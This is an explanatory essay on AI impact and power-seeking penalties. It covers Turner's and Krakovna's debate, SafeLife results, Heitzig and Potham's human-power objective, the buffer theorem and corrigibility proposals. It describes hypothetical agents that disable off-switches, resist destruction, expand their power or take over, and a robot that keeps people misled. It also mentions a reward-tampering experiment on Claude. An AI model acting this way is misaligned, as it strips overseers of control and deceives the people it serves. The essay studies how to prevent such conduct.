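With auxiliary rewards, the agent is not following the best plan for the goal that the penalty tracks, so its actions keep changing how well it could achieve that goal, even if its predictions are perfect. If a widget robot uses up steel that could have made bolts, the reward it could earn from making bolts falls. Shah thought such changes were quite a good proxy for power. He expected the proxy to fail only in very strange circumstances or when an agent was trying to defeat it, so he did not think it would be safe for a superintelligence.

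Turner replied that he meant power in the intuitive sense, as the opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. In that sense, gaining a large sum of money increases an agent's power even if the agent foresaw it. Shah answered that if intuitive ideas count, "be nice" and "do what I mean" would also solve the problem. He granted that there was more hope of defining power than niceness without reference to people. Turner concluded that the idea was right, but that this should make people only slightly more optimistic about actual formulas for a superintelligent agent.

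The factory shows what auxiliary rewards can add. Suppose its machines have a second button that makes bolts, and the auxiliary reward is 1 per bolt, while R still rewards only widgets. The best plan for bolts is worth 18 with one machine and 20 with two. The action values for bolts are then:

- 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 for idling;
- 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 for pressing the widget button, so the penalty is 0;
- 0.9 × 20 = 18 for building, so the raw penalty is 1.8.

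Without scaling, the robot works but does not expand when λ is above about 4.4, which is close to the threshold of 4 for the future-value penalty on R. The auxiliary penalty on building is again small because the best plan for bolts also includes building the second machine.

The two penalties differ much more when each widget takes two steps. The penalty on the robot's own future value applied every time the robot reached for the widget button, and no λ made it work without expanding. Reaching for the widget button doesn't change the robot's ability to make bolts, provided it can press the bolt button from any position. The auxiliary penalty on honest work is therefore zero, and the robot works without expanding at any λ above about 2.1.

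A single auxiliary reward could also depend on where the arm is, and then reaching would incur a penalty. Averaging over many goals reduces this problem. Suppose reaching raises the value of five goals by 0.1 and lowers the value of five others by 0.1, while building a second machine raises all ten by 1.8. The average gain is zero for reaching and 1.8 for building. If the designer averages the absolute changes instead, the penalty for reaching is 0.1, only an eighteenth of the penalty for building, whereas equation 5 penalised the two equally.

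In January 2021 Turner said he had come to think that penalising average gains across goals was better than penalising gains in the agent's own value, and that the average penalty led to "more sensible incentives". He still thought there might be a good way to penalise an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal, but that equation 5 wasn't a good way to do it.

Auxiliary rewards also keep the primary reward out of the penalty, because R does not appear in it. Finishing a task can still be heavily penalised if it ends every other opportunity, as it did in the grid worlds, where reaching the goal ended the episode and incurred a penalty of λ. A delivery robot that powers down for good after its last parcel would have the same problem, since all its auxiliary values would fall to zero. The designer could let the robot keep running after the delivery, or calculate the auxiliary values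 as if it did. Ignoring losses in auxiliary value would also remove this penalty, but then the robot could spill paint without being penalised.

### Krakovna's objections

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna was surprised that Turner had chosen the agent's own reward. She wrote that if that reward were a good approximation of what people want, nobody would need an impact measure. She argued that random auxiliary rewards have a decent chance of covering the outcomes that matter to people. Turner answered that he wasn't using the agent's reward as a stand-in for human values. He wanted to remove the agent's reason to take power, because his catastrophic convergence conjecture implies that doing so would remove the usual cause of catastrophe.

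Krakovna gave three reasons for rejecting the own-goal penalty, whatever its motivation. She thought it set the task reward directly against the penalty, so that the agent would either do nothing or optimise R, depending on λ. She suggested an experiment to check this. The objection does not hold for equation 5 in the factory where a press takes one step, because the robot works without expanding at any λ above 7.2. It does hold when each widget takes two steps, and most real jobs take many more.

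Her second reason was Shah's, that the agent's value under its own reward is a poor proxy for power.

The third was that an own-goal penalty cannot prevent side effects even in principle. It penalises gains in V*, and breaking a vase does not help the agent earn R, so the penalty does not discourage the agent from breaking it. A penalty on lost auxiliary value does discourage an agent from breaking things that matter for other goals.

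Turner accepted that his penalty would do badly in an environment such as SafeLife, but he considered that a different kind of problem. A SafeLife level contains nobody from whom the agent could take power. People can affect the level only through the agent, so it protects their options by preserving its own abilities. Turner was concerned with getting a superintelligent agent to put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. He thought such an agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would realise that breaking them would get it into trouble. Krakovna replied that if she cared only about the green patterns in a SafeLife level, it would be catastrophic for her if an agent destroyed them all, whether or not it sought power.

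She also doubted the conjecture itself. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can all happen without anyone taking over the world, so a capable AI could cause them without taking over. In her example, an AI works in a synthetic biology laboratory and earns reward for designing novel viruses. It accidentally lets one escape, and the resulting pandemic kills most or all life on the planet. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, the own-goal penalty doesn't apply to it. But the penalty does apply when the AI reads a biology textbook, because reading makes it better at designing viruses.

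Suppose, using the factory's numbers, that the AI earns 1 for each virus, designs one per step, and can spend a step reading a textbook that doubles its output. The raw future-value penalty for reading is 2. If a virus escapes but the laboratory keeps running, V* does not change, so the penalty is 0.

The conjecture allows exceptions, so the example does not refute it. But the example is a serious objection to relying on this penalty alone, because the accident is not strange and does not require the AI to be clever. A penalty on lost auxiliary value could discourage the AI from letting the virus escape, if the pandemic would destroy something the auxiliary reward depends on and the AI predicts the loss.

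By the end of the exchange, Turner agreed that his equations did not work as well as he had hoped. He called approaches based on the agent's own reward "wildly inappropriate" for problems like SafeLife, though he remained slightly more optimistic about them for superintelligent agents.

### What happened in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues chose SafeLife because the earlier grid worlds were small, with dozens of states and one possible side effect per level. SafeLife has billions of states, and a disturbed pattern can keep changing long after the agent has left. The experiments tested the original idea of preserving auxiliary values, so they are not evidence for the own-goal penalty.

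The agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells and could move, do nothing, or create or destroy a neighbouring cell. It earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, which stood for everything the designer had forgotten to mention. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted. Disturbing one green pattern usually added about 4 to the score.

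A random reward function over so many possible views would have been very hard to learn, so the researchers used a neural network to generate the reward instead. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The network then learned to compress each view into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Nobody chose it to reflect green cells. The agent spent the next million steps learning the auxiliary action values and the last 3.9 million learning its task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

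The researchers tuned the settings on the easiest building task and then used them on all four, with somewhat longer or differently divided training on the two harder building tasks. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, the results were:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, easy version | slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
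| Build among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

In the separate runs on the easy building task, where the agent froze at high penalty strengths, the reduction was smaller.

A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state did better on side effects in two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, but the agent using it earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, that agent usually wandered about and earned nothing. The auxiliary penalty was small when an agent pushed crates around, since the agent could push them back.

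Only a narrow range of penalty strengths worked. On the easy building task, the agent earned 30.9 at a final λ of 0.1, but only 12.1 at 0.5, 3.2 at 1 and nothing at 5. Its side-effect score fell from 2.19 to 0 as λ rose, mostly because it was doing less.

Turner and colleagues were surprised that one arbitrary auxiliary reward was enough. They suspected that destroying a pattern lowers optimal value under a wide range of reward functions, so the damage would show up in almost any one of them. But the agent earned less as they added auxiliary rewards, falling from 29.6 with two to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight, although their explanation suggests that adding more should do no harm. In the earlier grid worlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without hurting the task, and they could not explain the difference.

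They also noticed that the agent learned faster once the penalty began, and wondered whether the penalty was acting as a shaping reward. If so, part of the good task performance came from easier learning, and a designer could learn little from that part about an agent that already plans well.

Most runs tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the best setting earned almost as much reward as the unpenalised agent (32.0 against 32.1), but reduced the side-effect score only from 5.04 to 3.95. The researchers also warned that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect. The escaped virus could be one such effect if the auxiliary reward depended only on what the AI could see inside the laboratory.

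### People's goals

Shah described a gap between what these penalties measure and what designers want. To prevent a catastrophe for people, an AI should avoid reducing people's ability to get what they want, but Turner's penalty limits the AI's ability to pursue its own, different goal. Keeping the AI weak would protect people's ability to pursue their goals if that ability depended only on how much power the AI had. Shah did not believe the penalty would keep the AI weak unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing.

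Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring people's ability directly. Their robot's only objective is to increase people's long-term power. It has no task reward and no information about or estimate of what anyone currently wants, but it needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had various goals.

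A goal here is a set of states that a person might want, such as being in a particular room. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's capability for a goal as the discounted probability of attaining it. The probability reflects how the person and the robot would actually behave, including the person's mistakes. The person's power in bits is then

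I = log₂ Σ C²

where C is the capability for each possible goal. Treating a certain attainment as a capability of 1, a person who can choose freely between two outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, has four goals with a capability of ½ each, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring the capabilities makes reliable options count for more. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice.

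To combine people, the robot uses

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with least power. With ξ = 1, a person with four certain options contributes ¼ to the sum and a person with one contributes 1. Two people with four options each therefore have P = 1. If the robot takes three options from one of them, P falls to about −0.3, and even unlimited power for the other could raise it only towards 0.

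The robot then combines P over all later times, giving less weight to the distant future and counting unequal or uncertain futures as worse. It maximises the result "softly", taking better actions more often but not always. Heitzig and Potham chose this because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a strict maximiser might sacrifice those.

In a small world that always ends, the robot can calculate all of this by working backwards from the final states. In larger worlds, it learns in two phases. It first learns how a person would act for each possible goal, then holds that model fixed while learning which of its own actions leave people most able to succeed. Heitzig and Potham tried this in a grid world where a locked door stood between a person and a green square. The robot did not know that the person wanted to reach the square, and treated every open cell as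 a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

The other results come from calculations on simple cases. A robot that offers a menu will limit the menu's length, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. If the person's degree of rationality is 2 on the model's scale, the best menu has about six items.

The robot may also ask for confirmation before it obeys. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step by 0.99. In Heitzig and Potham's revised model, the person's capability is about 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking twice gives slightly less than 0.96 because of the delay. In the 2025 model the robot asked twice, because its formula ignored the time spent on the successful attempt.

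In some other cases, though, this objective can give a helpful robot a reason to resist shutdown, which is what Turner wanted a penalty to prevent. The robot usually lets people pause it but not destroy it, because once destroyed it could never help them again. In one calculation, where a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot keeps the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

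The robot can also become very powerful itself. Heitzig and Potham imagine a series of boxes full of switches that each control part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot hands over the switches people can use, keeps the others and opens the next box, because stopping to hand over switches they can't use would delay the next increase in human power. It soon controls more of the world than people do. The objective discourages this only if it reduces people's power.

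### Whether measuring people's power spares the task

Heitzig and Potham's robot has no primary reward, so no penalty can fall on reward it earns from a task. This removes the immediate-reward problem, but it also means the designer can no longer ask for widgets directly. The robot makes widgets only if doing so adds to what people can attain, for example because it has committed itself to following their instructions.

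The distinction between having something and being able to get it also matters when measuring people's power. Heitzig and Potham count a goal that a person has already attained as a full capability of 1, whereas Turner left reward already earned out of his measure of power. Heitzig and Potham need this rule because carrying out an irreversible request uses up the person's choice. Suppose a person can have either of two things, and the robot permanently delivers one. The person's power falls from about 1 bit to 0. Without the rule, the sum inside the logarithm would be zero and the person's power would be minus infinity, so the robot would have an overwhelming reason to put off obeying. Even with the rule, the robot has some reason to delay, but it does eventually obey, because a person whose instructions never take effect has no real choice.

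A designer who wants a robot to pursue R can use human power as a constraint instead. Heitzig and Potham suggest forbidding any action that would make long-term human power lower than if people kept the power they have now. The robot would then maximise R among the remaining actions. Pressing the button in the factory leaves people's options unchanged, so the robot keeps its whole reward at any setting, however many steps each widget takes.

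The constraint would permit some things that Turner wanted to prevent. It would let the robot expand freely by building a second machine on empty ground, as long as this didn't reduce anyone's options. The robot could not take over a neighbour's workshop if that left the neighbour with less power and nobody else gained enough to make up for it. It would also have to prevent the virus from escaping, provided its model predicted the escape and the effect on people. For a designer worried about harm to people, these limits are better than those set by V*, but they depend on the robot's model of people being right. The constraint may also rule out every action if human power will fall whatever the robot does.

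The measure also depends on which goals the designer lists. If the list includes drinking coffee from each of eight different cups, a person with a full cupboard gains 3 bits from a choice that hardly matters. The robot may even do better by misleading people. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each expect the other to act selfishly, so each does best by cooperating. Both then reach their goals with probability ¾. If they had correct beliefs and settled into a stable pattern, one would succeed for certain and the other only a third of the time. The robot prefers the more equal result, so it leaves both people with false beliefs.

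The grid world with the locked door had only one person and one robot. The 2026 paper leaves further experiments to a companion paper, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. One danger they name is "wishful thinking", in which the robot's training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave. A robot with such a model could reduce people's real options while its measure of their power stayed high.

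## Setting the penalty's strength and testing the agent

Whichever ability the penalty tracks, the designer still has to choose λ. Turner advises starting with a severe penalty, lowering it slowly until the agent does something useful, and stopping there. This is safe only if useful plans become attractive to the agent well before catastrophic ones do.

### The buffer theorem

Turner worked out a condition that guarantees this. He gives each plan a utility, which is the discounted reward it earns, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. He also gives it an impact, which is its total discounted penalty before multiplying by λ. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

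utility − λ × impact

Doing nothing has no impact. The theorem compares two values of the penalty's strength, λ, as it is lowered. By the first value, the agent is sure to have started doing something reasonable. At the second, lower value, a catastrophic plan could first be best. There is an α-buffer if the first value is at least 1 + α times the second. With a 2-buffer, λ can fall to a third of the first value before a catastrophe becomes possible.

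In Turner's example, a 2-buffer exists if every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Suppose the largest impact of a reasonable plan is 1, and reasonable plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7. A catastrophe has a utility of at most 1 and an impact of at least 10, so it is worse than doing nothing whenever λ is above 0.1. When λ is below 0.3, the best reasonable plan is worth more than 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 after the penalty, so it beats every plan with a utility under 0.4. As λ is lowered, the agent is useful by 0.3 and cannot choose a catastrophe until 0.1. In general, 1 + α is the ratio of impacts multiplied by the spread in utility.

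This estimate is cautious, because a catastrophe has to beat the reasonable plan as well as inaction. Turner compares this to choosing between two jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. Someone whose time is worth $10 an hour would gain $5 from the newspapers but $10 from the lawn. Similarly, a catastrophe offers at most 0.6 more utility than the worst reasonable plan and has at least 9 more impact, so it cannot be best until λ falls below about 0.067. The two strengths now differ by a factor of 4.5. Turner calls this a 4.5-buffer, although by his own definition it is a 3.5-buffer.

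The designer needs a lower bound on the ratio of impacts and a rough idea of how much utility reasonable plans earn, but not a list of every plan or an estimate of how much R overrates a catastrophe. Turner accepts that this reasoning will be informal. Utility must also have an upper limit. When a commenter imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, Turner answered that no plan can have a utility above 1.

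The buffer is relative, so it can't be used to choose a starting value for λ. A team that begins at λ = 1 may already be in the range where catastrophes are best. Turner suggests using a harmless act, such as making one paperclip, as the unit of impact. If λ starts at 1 divided by the impact of making one paperclip, no plan with more impact than making one paperclip is worth doing. The designer must then lower λ in small enough steps. With a 2-buffer, halving λ each time cannot skip the safe range, but dividing it by five can.

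Overman and Bayati instead adjust λ during use, raising it after an observed harm and lowering it otherwise, but they say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### How penalties on work shrink the buffer

In the factory, we can treat steady work as the reasonable plan and expansion as the catastrophe. The table gives each plan's total impact, with γ = 0.9.

| Penalty | Impact of steady work | Impact of expansion | As λ falls, the robot |
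|---|---|---|---|
| Full-value, unscaled | 10 | 19.8 | works below 1, expands below 0.82 |
| Future-value, unscaled | 0 | 2 | works at any λ, expands below 4 |
| Increase-only, unscaled, two-step widgets | 4.99 | 5.93 | expands below 1.44 |
| Increase-only (equation 5), two-step widgets | 5.85 | 6.37 | expands below 1.34 |

The full-value penalty counts the reward for every widget, so steady work has about half the impact of expansion. Once λ is low enough for the agent to make its first widget, the designer can lower it by only 18% more before the agent builds a second machine. If the penalty leaves out immediate reward, steady work has an impact of 0, so the ratio of expansion's impact to that of steady work has no upper limit.

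When each widget takes two steps, the penalties on reaching for the button bring the ratio back down to between 1.1 and 1.2. Turner's procedure then fails badly, because the robot idles as the designer lowers λ, and its first action is to expand.

Turner thought equation 5 would be safe if it penalised catastrophic gains in power about ten times as much as the most impactful reasonable plan. But on long jobs, it can penalise a reasonable plan more than a catastrophic gain in power. For example, at a discount of 0.996, ten moves towards an ordinary reward have a total impact of about 9.9, while building a second machine in one step has an impact of about 1.

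### The gridworld experiments

The first evidence on penalty strength came from the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, where the penalty tracked auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues tested agents on five levels, each with one side effect to avoid. They designed the off-switch level themselves and took the other four from earlier work. The side effects were:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck;
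- bumping into a person who is pacing up and down;
- disabling an off-switch;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back;
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square or, in the vase level, for the rescue. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score for the side effect, but the agent never observed this penalty. Each of its 30 auxiliary rewards gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. By default, λ was 0.67 and γ was 0.996. The agent learned over 6,000 episodes, moving randomly for the first 4,000, and the researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials.

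An ordinary learner caused the side effect in the first three levels. The learner with the penalty failed only the off-switch level, and a version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five levels. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate level. When the discount was low, the auxiliary values depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving incurred a large penalty.

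When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal, because ending the episode incurred a penalty of λ. In the crate level, the side effect reappeared when λ was very small. Turner and colleagues concluded that a designer could "seemingly" lower λ until the agent became effective, which is an early form of the procedure.

These results show that a workable range existed in small levels with one known side effect. They provide little evidence about the ratio of impacts that the theorem depends on, because no level contained anything like a catastrophic gain in power. The upper limit of 1 came from how the episodes ended, not from how much damage the agent did.

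### The off-switch test

Turner later ran equation 5 on the off-switch level, which he calls Correction. The designers shut the agent down after two steps unless it disables the switch, so it cannot both reach the goal and accept shutdown. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal.

With the original auxiliary penalty and one step of lookahead, the agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, but under equation 5 it did so only up to λ = 0.125. This penalty came entirely from the route to the goal.

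The length of the route may explain this apparent eightfold improvement. Under equation 5, the highest λ at which an agent will do a job is roughly 1 divided by the number of moves before the reward. At a discount of 0.996, the exact formula gives 0.140 for seven moves and 0.122 for eight. A route of about that length would therefore produce a threshold close to Turner's 0.125, and such a route is plausible in a level with about 19 states.

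The off-switch adds nothing to the penalty. Any best step that earns no immediate reward incurs a penalty of λ/γ, whether the agent is disabling a switch or crossing an empty floor. Above λ = 0.125, the agent accepts shutdown because the trip is no longer worth making, so it should also refuse a trip of the same length in a room with no switch. A designer can check this by removing the switch and running the same route. If the agent stops making the trip at the same λ, its acceptance of shutdown shows only that the penalty discourages walking.

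### Krakovna's strawberry test

Krakovna said that a single off-switch level was far from enough to validate the own-goal penalty. She proposed an environment in which the agent can do one of three things:

- put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world;
- put a strawberry on a plate while taking over the world;
- do nothing.

The penalty succeeds if some λ produces the first outcome, and fails if changing λ only switches the agent between the other two. She wanted the environment to exclude helper agents so that the result would not depend on the loophole Armstrong had described.

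Suppose a successful placement earns 1, but someone eats the strawberry first 20% of the time. Taking over adds one step and makes success certain. Let n be the number of moves before the placement, and assume the discount is close to 1. Under equation 5, the ordinary plan would be worth about 0.8 − nλ, and taking over would be worth about 1 − (n + 1)λ.

With two moves, the agent does nothing until λ falls to 0.4, then places the strawberry, and takes over only when λ is below 0.2. The agent therefore passes the test with a 1-buffer. With five moves, the ordinary plan is better than doing nothing only when λ is below 0.16, but taking over is already better than doing nothing below about 0.167, so as λ falls, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to taking over, as Krakovna feared.

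A useful version of her test would therefore vary the distance to the plate and record the range of λ that produces each outcome, because a pass at one distance could mean only that the task was short. There appears to be no published test of this kind, and no later experiment on a penalty that tracks the agent's own reward.

### Ranking the terms instead of tuning λ

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid the search for a good λ. Corrigible here means that people can shut the agent down or correct it. The agent's objective has five terms, in order of priority:

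1. wait for a person's approval before acting;
2. keep the off-switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. have little impact on a set of auxiliary scores;
5. earn the task reward, which has an upper and a lower limit.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these terms, with weights α₁ to α₅. The gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain in task reward can make up for a loss in a safety term. For the fourth and fifth terms, the condition is

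α₄ > (2B/c) × α₅

Here B is the largest size of the task reward, and c is the smallest impact penalty that has to outweigh it. The ratio α₄/α₅ plays the same role as λ. If B = 1 and c = 0.01, the ratio must be above 200. Turner would start with a strength like this and lower it, whereas Nayebi's agent keeps it permanently. Nayebi's agent can do only useful work that doesn't change the auxiliary scores, so the designer must choose those scores carefully.

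The impact term doesn't count immediate reward. It compares the auxiliary scores of the states the agent expects after acting and after doing nothing, and the task reward is in a separate term. But work can still be penalised for its results. For example, if one auxiliary score measures whether the bench is clear, making a widget lowers that score.

The 2025 version compared the result of acting with the world as it was before the action, so the agent could be penalised for changes it had no part in. Nayebi's 2026 workshop version compares the result of acting with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step, as Turner and colleagues do. The separate term for the off-switch also avoids a weakness of the future-value penalty. If the agent disables the switch, the off-switch term falls from 1 to 0 at once, even if the designers would have given the agent another step in which to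 disable it.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act, wait for a person or shut itself down. In that setting, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. It pursues the task reward only within those limits. Another theorem extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves. It also puts an upper bound on the probability of failure when the agent has learned the five terms imperfectly.

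The many-round theorem requires the safety margin in each round to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task reward. The margin for the impact term is at most α₄, and M is more than 4α₄ because the other three safety weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, but the grid worlds used 0.996. The theorem as stated covers only extremely short-sighted agents and gives a designer little assurance about one that plans ahead.

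The ranking doesn't remove all tuning either. The 2025 version lists automatic calibration of the gaps as future work, and the 2026 version says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible but doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards.

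### When the penalty is part of training

The buffer theorem assumes an agent that picks the best plan under its adjusted reward. Turner argued in 2022 that policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely after they lead to reward, does not generally produce such an agent. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as its ability to recognise rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button exists without caring whether anyone presses it.

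Others disagree. The writer Gwern, cited in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner now thinks this outcome is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is before this kind of training begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that seeks reward for its own sake. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude to alter its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

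If Turner is right, a penalty used in training discourages particular behaviour without necessarily teaching the agent a general aversion to power. A factory robot penalised for building machines might stop building them and start renting them. An agent can learn only from penalties it has received. The gridworld agents could try every kind of damage in their levels, but no designer can let a capable agent attempt takeovers so that it learns to avoid them.

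The trained agent may also pursue something other than R. Turner argued for tracking V* because it limits how much adjusted reward the agent can gain. If the robot has come to value the number of machines it controls, V* under R no longer limits how much it can gain by its own standards.

Gradually lowering λ during training is also risky, because an agent that has learned to idle under a severe penalty rarely tries anything and may keep idling after useful work has become worthwhile. The designer, seeing no change, may then lower λ so far that a catastrophe becomes the agent's best plan. Training a fresh agent at each value of λ avoids this. The SafeLife experiments raised λ during training, so they did not test Turner's procedure.

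The designer can instead apply the penalty when the agent chooses, by having it calculate the penalty for each possible action. The planning agents in the grid worlds worked this way. The factory calculations then apply directly, provided the agent chooses by the adjusted score and estimates future value accurately.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent stops working as λ nears 1, even when each job takes one step | The penalty counts immediate reward, or finishing the job ends every auxiliary opportunity |
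| It does nothing until λ falls, then goes straight to expanding | Approach steps incur penalties, or the scale grows with the agent's power |
| It prefers small immediate rewards to better jobs that need preparation | Approach steps incur penalties |
| It expands at every λ | R contains shaping that already rewards the means |
| It accepts shutdown, but also refuses equally long trips with no off-switch | λ is too high for any job of that length |
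| It builds a helper and then idles without a penalty | The comparison with one step of inaction misses the helper's power |
| It breaks things that don't affect its task | The penalty tracks only the agent's own reward |
| It avoids the means of expansion it met in training but uses new ones | Training discouraged particular actions and did not teach a general limit |
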